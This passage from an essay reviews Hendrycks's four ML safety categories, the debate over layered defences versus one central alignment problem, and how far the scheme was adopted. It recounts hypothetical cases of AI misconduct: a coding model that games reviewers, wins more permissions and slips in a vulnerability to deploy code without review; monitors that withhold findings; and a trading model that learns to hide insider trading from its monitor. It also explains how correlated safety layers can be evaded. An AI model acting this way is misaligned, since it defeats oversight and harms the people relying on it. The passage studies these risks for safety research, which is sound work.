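Under this wide definition, the maze agent counts as misaligned, but the network that misread its goal seems to count too, since that error also came from its training. Many ordinary errors of generalisation would then be misalignment, so the definition doesn't answer the newsletter's objection.

The commenter's narrower test is more useful because it separates failures that need different remedies. A model that did harm unknowingly may only need more information or ability, and DeepMind's plan recommends more capable systems as a remedy for mistakes. But greater ability will make a model that did harm knowingly more dangerous. By this test, the maze agent belongs under robustness, and a capable model that understands its instructions but pursues something else belongs under alignment.

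The test is getting easier to apply, as the commenter expected. Researchers can ask a model whether it broke the rules, as in OpenAI's confession work, or train a simple classifier to predict the answer from the model's internal activity. Neither method is conclusive, because a model that recognises a breach when asked may not have recognised it at the time.

### Many layers or one central problem

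There is a larger disagreement behind these choices of heading, about whether safety will come from many imperfect protections or from solving one problem.

The 2021 agenda illustrates the first view with a row of Swiss cheese slices, one for each kind of work. Every slice has holes, but a hazard gets through only where the holes in every slice line up, so no slice has to be perfect. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that all four kinds of work are necessary because even a model with a well-chosen objective could misread an extreme event, and an attacker could take over the software it runs on.

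In the talk, Hendrycks was "suspicious" of the idea of solving the alignment problem, because the risks affect so many parts of society. He did not see it as a mathematical problem that someone like Poincaré could solve. He thought competitive pressure between developers would matter more than anything else, and an aligned model does not remove that pressure.

Misuse is probably the best argument for layers, because a model that does exactly what its user wants is also useful to a terrorist. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) accept that misaligned AGI could be catastrophic, but argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. They think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle, and in the meantime they recommend robustness, methods for controlling AI systems and, above all, good governance.

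The argument for a central problem starts from the possibility that a capable model with the wrong goal will look for holes in its safeguards, which ordinary hazards don't do. Shah and colleagues worry most about deceptive alignment, in which a model knowingly pursues a long-term goal that its developers don't want and disempowers people to achieve it. Such a model can behave well in tests because that helps it later.

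In their example, a company rewards a coding model whenever one of its changes goes into use. The model's goal becomes getting its changes accepted rather than writing good code. At first it only takes shortcuts that reviewers are unlikely to notice. The company sees good results, gives the model more permissions and checks it less. The model then slips in a vulnerability that lets it deploy code without review. The monitoring missed the danger, and the good results it reported were the company's reason for granting the extra permissions.

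Monitoring depends on alignment in another way. People cannot check the work of a much more capable system by themselves, so they will need AI monitors, and a misaligned monitor might deliberately withhold what it finds. On this view, the other layers give researchers more time, but someone must eventually build a model that isn't trying to get past them.

The strength of this argument depends on how likely such models are. Hubinger and colleagues claim only that developers will have to solve both the outer and the inner problem if they can't reliably prevent mesa-optimizers. In 2025, Shah and colleagues thought it very likely that models would learn to plan, and likely that training would reward some misaligned goal. They were least confident that models would develop undesirable long-term goals through goal misgeneralization, which they rated from very unlikely to plausible and had not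 yet seen happen.

In practice, the two sides are closer than this suggests. Hendrycks agreed with a questioner that preventing a hazard can work better than protecting against it, and he counts alignment as prevention. He also admitted that the Swiss cheese model is flawed because it treats an accident as a simple chain of events. DeepMind plans to train an aligned model but still treat it as an untrusted insider, with limited access and constant monitoring.

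### When one layer weakens another

The cheese picture is most reassuring when the layers fail independently. Suppose that three layers each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their failures are unrelated, the share that gets past all three is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000.

But layers often overlap, like the monitor that stopped only tricks the grader would have rejected anyway. If the second and third layers each miss half of what reaches them, the share is

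0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025, or 1 in 40.

That is 25 times as many, although each layer tested alone could have the same 10% failure rate. A model with information about the weaknesses of all three could do much better still by attempting only actions that they all miss. The 2023 overview recommends diverse layers, so that the strengths of one make up for the weaknesses of another. This reduces the overlap in what they miss, but it doesn't stop one layer from damaging another.

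Shah and colleagues advise developers to be wary of using a monitor as a training signal, because the model might learn to hide bad behaviour instead of giving it up. In one of their hypothetical cases, a model trades on the stock market. Training rewards it for making money and penalises it for insider trading only when someone catches it, so it is still rewarded for profitable insider trading that nobody notices.

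A model can avoid such a penalty either by not cheating or by cheating where the monitor can't see, and training can reinforce both. The model doesn't have to intend to hide anything. The trading model might come to "honestly believe" that its actions were legitimate, perhaps by forgetting the fraud. In the newsletter's terms, a measure meant to improve alignment would have weakened monitoring. Fewer frauds would be caught, but that number would also become a less reliable measure of what the model did.

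This possibility is a reason not to add up layers as if they were independent. It gives less support to the view that only alignment matters, because developers can keep running the monitor without using its outputs in training. To keep detecting misbehaviour, though, they must leave some of what they detect unpunished.

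## Who has taken up the division, and what has it changed?

Hendrycks wanted the four categories to bring new people into safety research. He explained this in late 2021 in issue #167 of the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah's digest for people already interested in alignment. Shah let Hendrycks summarise "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" and add his own opinion.

The paper's target audience was machine learning researchers. Hendrycks thought it would take thousands of them to solve the problems it described, and he wanted over a third of the machine learning research community to work on safety. So the main discussions could not stay inside effective altruism, a small movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. He also doubted that "alignment philosophy arguments" would persuade researchers. He preferred to offer them interesting problems and make safety work prestigious.

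The authors avoided the term "AGI", which Hendrycks thought was a nonstarter for most academics. They only hinted at existential risks (those that could destroy humanity or permanently limit its future) or used the phrase "permanent catastrophe" instead.

### Two sets of reasons for the same problems

The headings suit that audience because they name kinds of work, some of which many researchers were already doing. Someone who studies why image classifiers fail can find the subject under robustness without accepting any claim about AGI. If the headings instead sorted research by how an AI might escape human control, the same person would first have to believe in that danger.

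In 2022 Hendrycks co-wrote Pragmatic AI Safety, a series of forum posts for people who already took existential risk seriously. The fifth post, *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, explains that much of the academic audience "would not have been receptive" to a full discussion of the subject. It then covers most of the same problems, with different reasons for working on them.

| Problem | Main reason given to machine learning researchers (2021) | Reason given to readers worried about existential risk (2022) |
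|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness | Attackers can fool classifiers and malware detectors | A powerful AI could exploit the mistakes in a learned model of human values |
| Anomaly detection | A person can check inputs that the model doesn't recognise | Operators could catch a rogue AI early, and hospitals could spot engineered germs |
| Backdoors | An attacker could get past a face-recognition system | Finding them is practice for finding a model that behaves well until nobody can stop it |
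| Cyber defence | Machine learning may make attacks cheaper and faster | Attacks could start a war between great powers, or put powerful models in reckless hands |

The 2022 post starts with alignment instead of robustness. It also rates each problem from one to three for importance, neglectedness and tractability. It gives adversarial robustness three for importance but only one for neglectedness, and one paper in that area already had more than 10,000 citations. Starting with adversarial robustness is therefore a strange choice for someone looking for neglected work, though a good one for someone trying to recruit people.

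### Adoption by Hendrycks and his colleagues

Most of the clear uses of the scheme come from the people who made it. The Introduction to ML Safety course has a section for each category, the textbook keeps a modified version, and the prizes in MLSN #5 used it too. *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* invited papers under the same headings at one of the largest machine learning conferences. The workshop fits the plan particularly well because researchers already value presenting papers at conferences. Its announcement referred readers to the 2021 agenda for an overview of the research areas and to the 2022 post for how they relate to existential risk.

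This shows how hard the group promoted the scheme, but little about whether anyone else accepted it. The group has also become less committed to it, and the newsletter no longer uses the headings.

### Adoption by others

*Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024) makes the fullest outside use of the four categories. It reviews the problems listed by AI2050, a $125 million research programme backed by Eric and Wendy Schmidt. For the second problem, how to make AI systems safe and reliable, it names systemic safety, monitoring, robustness and alignment as the key approaches. The sentence listing them has no citation, but all four names match, including the unusual "systemic safety", so the list probably comes from the agenda or from something based on it.

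Leech and colleagues kept the category names but changed much of what they cover. Their monitoring section is almost entirely about interpretability. They put calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs under robustness, while Hendrycks puts both under monitoring. Their systemic safety section is about secure software and careful developers and users, whereas the agenda used the term for applications of machine learning. They treat alignment as a hard problem of its own, because they separate harm by incompetent systems from the task of getting competent ones to do what people want.

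*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes the four areas but does not organise its material by them. It compares them with the 2016 list in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which it describes as more directly focused on alignment and robustness, and says the newer scheme defines safety more broadly by adding monitoring and systemic effects. *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021) mentions the four areas in one sentence of its review of earlier surveys, with systemic safety still called "external safety", and then develops its own categories from engineering practice.

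Recent attempts to sort the whole field have used other schemes. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) used an OpenAI model to assign each safety paper to one of eight clusters, including alignment before deployment, testing and evaluation, and the safety of AI agents.

Like Hendrycks, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) want a field that people can join without being worried about existential risk. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, they sorted 383 papers into eight types of risk, adapted from a DeepMind list. One type is "lack of monitoring", but it doesn't match the newsletter's category. It includes interpretability methods, while a baseline method for detecting unfamiliar inputs comes under "noise and outliers". *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) also has a "lack of monitoring" heading, and one of the largest groups under it is risks from instrumental goals, such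 as gaining power as a means to something else. Hendrycks puts power-seeking under alignment. The shared word "monitoring" is therefore not evidence that either paper adopted his scheme.

### A funding call in similar words

The best candidate for influence on public funding is the National Science Foundation's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a call for research proposals. Its synopsis begins by observing that AI systems are growing, gaining new capabilities and entering high-stakes settings, three points that the agenda's abstract makes in the same order. The National Science Foundation says safety requires systems that are "robust to extreme events" and monitoring for "anomalous and unsafe behavior".

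In MLSN #9, the Center for AI Safety reported that the programme had $20 million, mostly for monitoring and robustness, and offered grants of up to $800,000. Open Philanthropy, a private funder interested in AI risk, recommended a $5 million grant towards it. The government later announced awards in *NSF invests $10.9M in the development of safe artificial intelligence technologies*.

Whoever drafted the call may well have read the agenda, but the only sign of this is the similar opening. The passage on what safety requires covers only two of the four areas, and engineers used the words "robust" and "monitoring" long before 2021.

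### What readers said

Shah welcomed the first issue of the ML Safety Newsletter in the same issue of his own newsletter. He was "very excited" because it covered papers relevant to safety that he had no time to read and often found hard to put in context. Hendrycks had meant the newsletter to draw machine learning researchers into safety, but Shah, an alignment researcher, valued it as a way to keep up with machine learning. He gave no opinion on the four categories.

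In *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, an oil and gas engineer describes expecting a field preoccupied with sudden leaps in AI ability and abstract ideas about agency, and being "pleasantly surprised" to find a systematic, practical approach. This is the clearest testimony that the course changed how someone saw the field, but the engineer had never worked in machine learning.

The same engineer found the four concepts "rather fuzzy" and had trouble seeing why many of the topics belonged in their sections. For example, the engineer asked why a model isn't already aligned if its goals carry over robustly from training to use. The engineer suggested that the training goals may have been wrong, but thought the problem would then be how to set goals in the first place.

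No study seems to have measured how the four categories affect readers' views, so the evidence is limited to adoption and testimony. The closest is a small pilot study by Gates and Burns (2022), *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, which asked 28 researchers who had published at major machine learning conferences to rate several introductions to AI safety. They preferred technical pieces by other machine learning researchers and disliked philosophical approaches and a focus on existential risk. A series of posts by Steinhardt, who co-wrote the agenda, ranked first.

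This supports Hendrycks's guess about what his audience would tolerate. Gates and Burns called for more collections of problems that mainstream researchers could start on immediately, which describes the agenda well. But they did not test the agenda itself. They also asked readers whether they liked, agreed with and learned from each piece, but not whether it changed their minds. One commenter guessed that a typical researcher would read Steinhardt's posts and carry on as before.

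There is no good measure of progress towards the one-third target either. Leech and colleagues put the output of technical AI research at 240,000 papers a year by 2022, a third of which is 80,000. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh counted 383 papers from all years up to November 2023. Their criteria were strict and they left out most work without peer review, so the real number is certainly much higher, but it would have to be hundreds of times higher to come close to 80,000. They also found that the number of papers had been growing since 2016, five years before the agenda, so the scheme can't have caused the whole rise.

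### Does the work just make models more capable?

If a robust or well-calibrated model is simply a better model, companies have every reason to build one anyway, and safety researchers may be speeding up the technology they worry about. The engineer raised this objection to the course. Making image classifiers robust to attack did not seem fundamentally different from making them better at classifying images, and calibration seemed to make models more powerful by improving their forecasts. (The newsletter's editors had a similar worry about research on goal misgeneralization.)

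Thomas Woodside replied that robustness to attack and general capability are anticorrelated, since robust models tend to be less accurate. He conceded that anomaly detection is somewhat more closely tied to capabilities. The 2022 post makes the same case about robustness for image models, with an exception for text, where training on misleading examples written by people seems to improve models generally.

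For calibration, the answer depends on what researchers measure. One common measure is the Brier score, the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Here are three invented models, each of which always gives the same confidence:

| Model | Confidence | Correct answers | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 90% | 70% | 0.25 |
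| The same model after recalibration | 70% | 70% | 0.21 |
| A more accurate model | 90% | 90% | 0.09 |

Recalibrating the first model improves its Brier score slightly without changing any of its answers. The third model is no better calibrated than the second, but it scores far better because it answers more questions correctly. A researcher trying to lower the Brier score may therefore end up doing ordinary capabilities work. Hendrycks advises safety researchers to use measures of only the gap between confidence and accuracy, which is 20 percentage points for the first model and zero for the other two.

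This is a good reply if "capability" means accuracy, but weaker if it means usefulness. A company can give more work to a model that knows when to ask for help, even if its answers are no better. Some robustness and monitoring work will probably speed up deployment in this way, and accuracy figures won't show it.

### One area among four, and a category for the rest

People who see alignment as the central problem might object to making it one of four categories, but no well-known alignment researcher seems to have published this objection to the newsletter's scheme specifically. The engineer came closest, suggesting that safety "mostly boils down to one thing", a failure of the model's objective to carry over to new situations. Woodside answered that there are many hard problems, which people will have to work on step by step.

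The four categories need not be equally important. The 2022 post gives all four of its alignment problems the top rating for importance, while calibration, cyber defence and better decision-making each get two out of three. When Hendrycks collected comments on the 2021 draft, some people thought certain alignment problems were unimportant, while others thought the same problems were the most critical. The authors responded by including most of those problems.

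The engineer criticized systemic safety more directly. He or she did not think it was a protective barrier in its own right, and wondered what defending models against hackers had to do with ML safety. Woodside replied that a responsible developer's precautions are of little use if someone steals the model and runs it irresponsibly. That is a convincing reason to include security, but it doesn't explain why forecasting belongs under the same heading.

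No named critic has made the broader charge that systemic safety is a category for leftovers, but the 2022 post gives it some support. It describes the section as "about using AI for furthering longtermist or EA goals", meaning the goals of people who give great moral weight to the distant future and of effective altruists. This describes the authors' wider aims rather than a kind of protection. Hendrycks had defined the category better in the Alignment Newsletter, as technical research that reduces governance risks. That definition would cover cyber defence and forecasting, but it would exclude the paper on international institutions that the ML Safety Newsletter put in the category in 2023.
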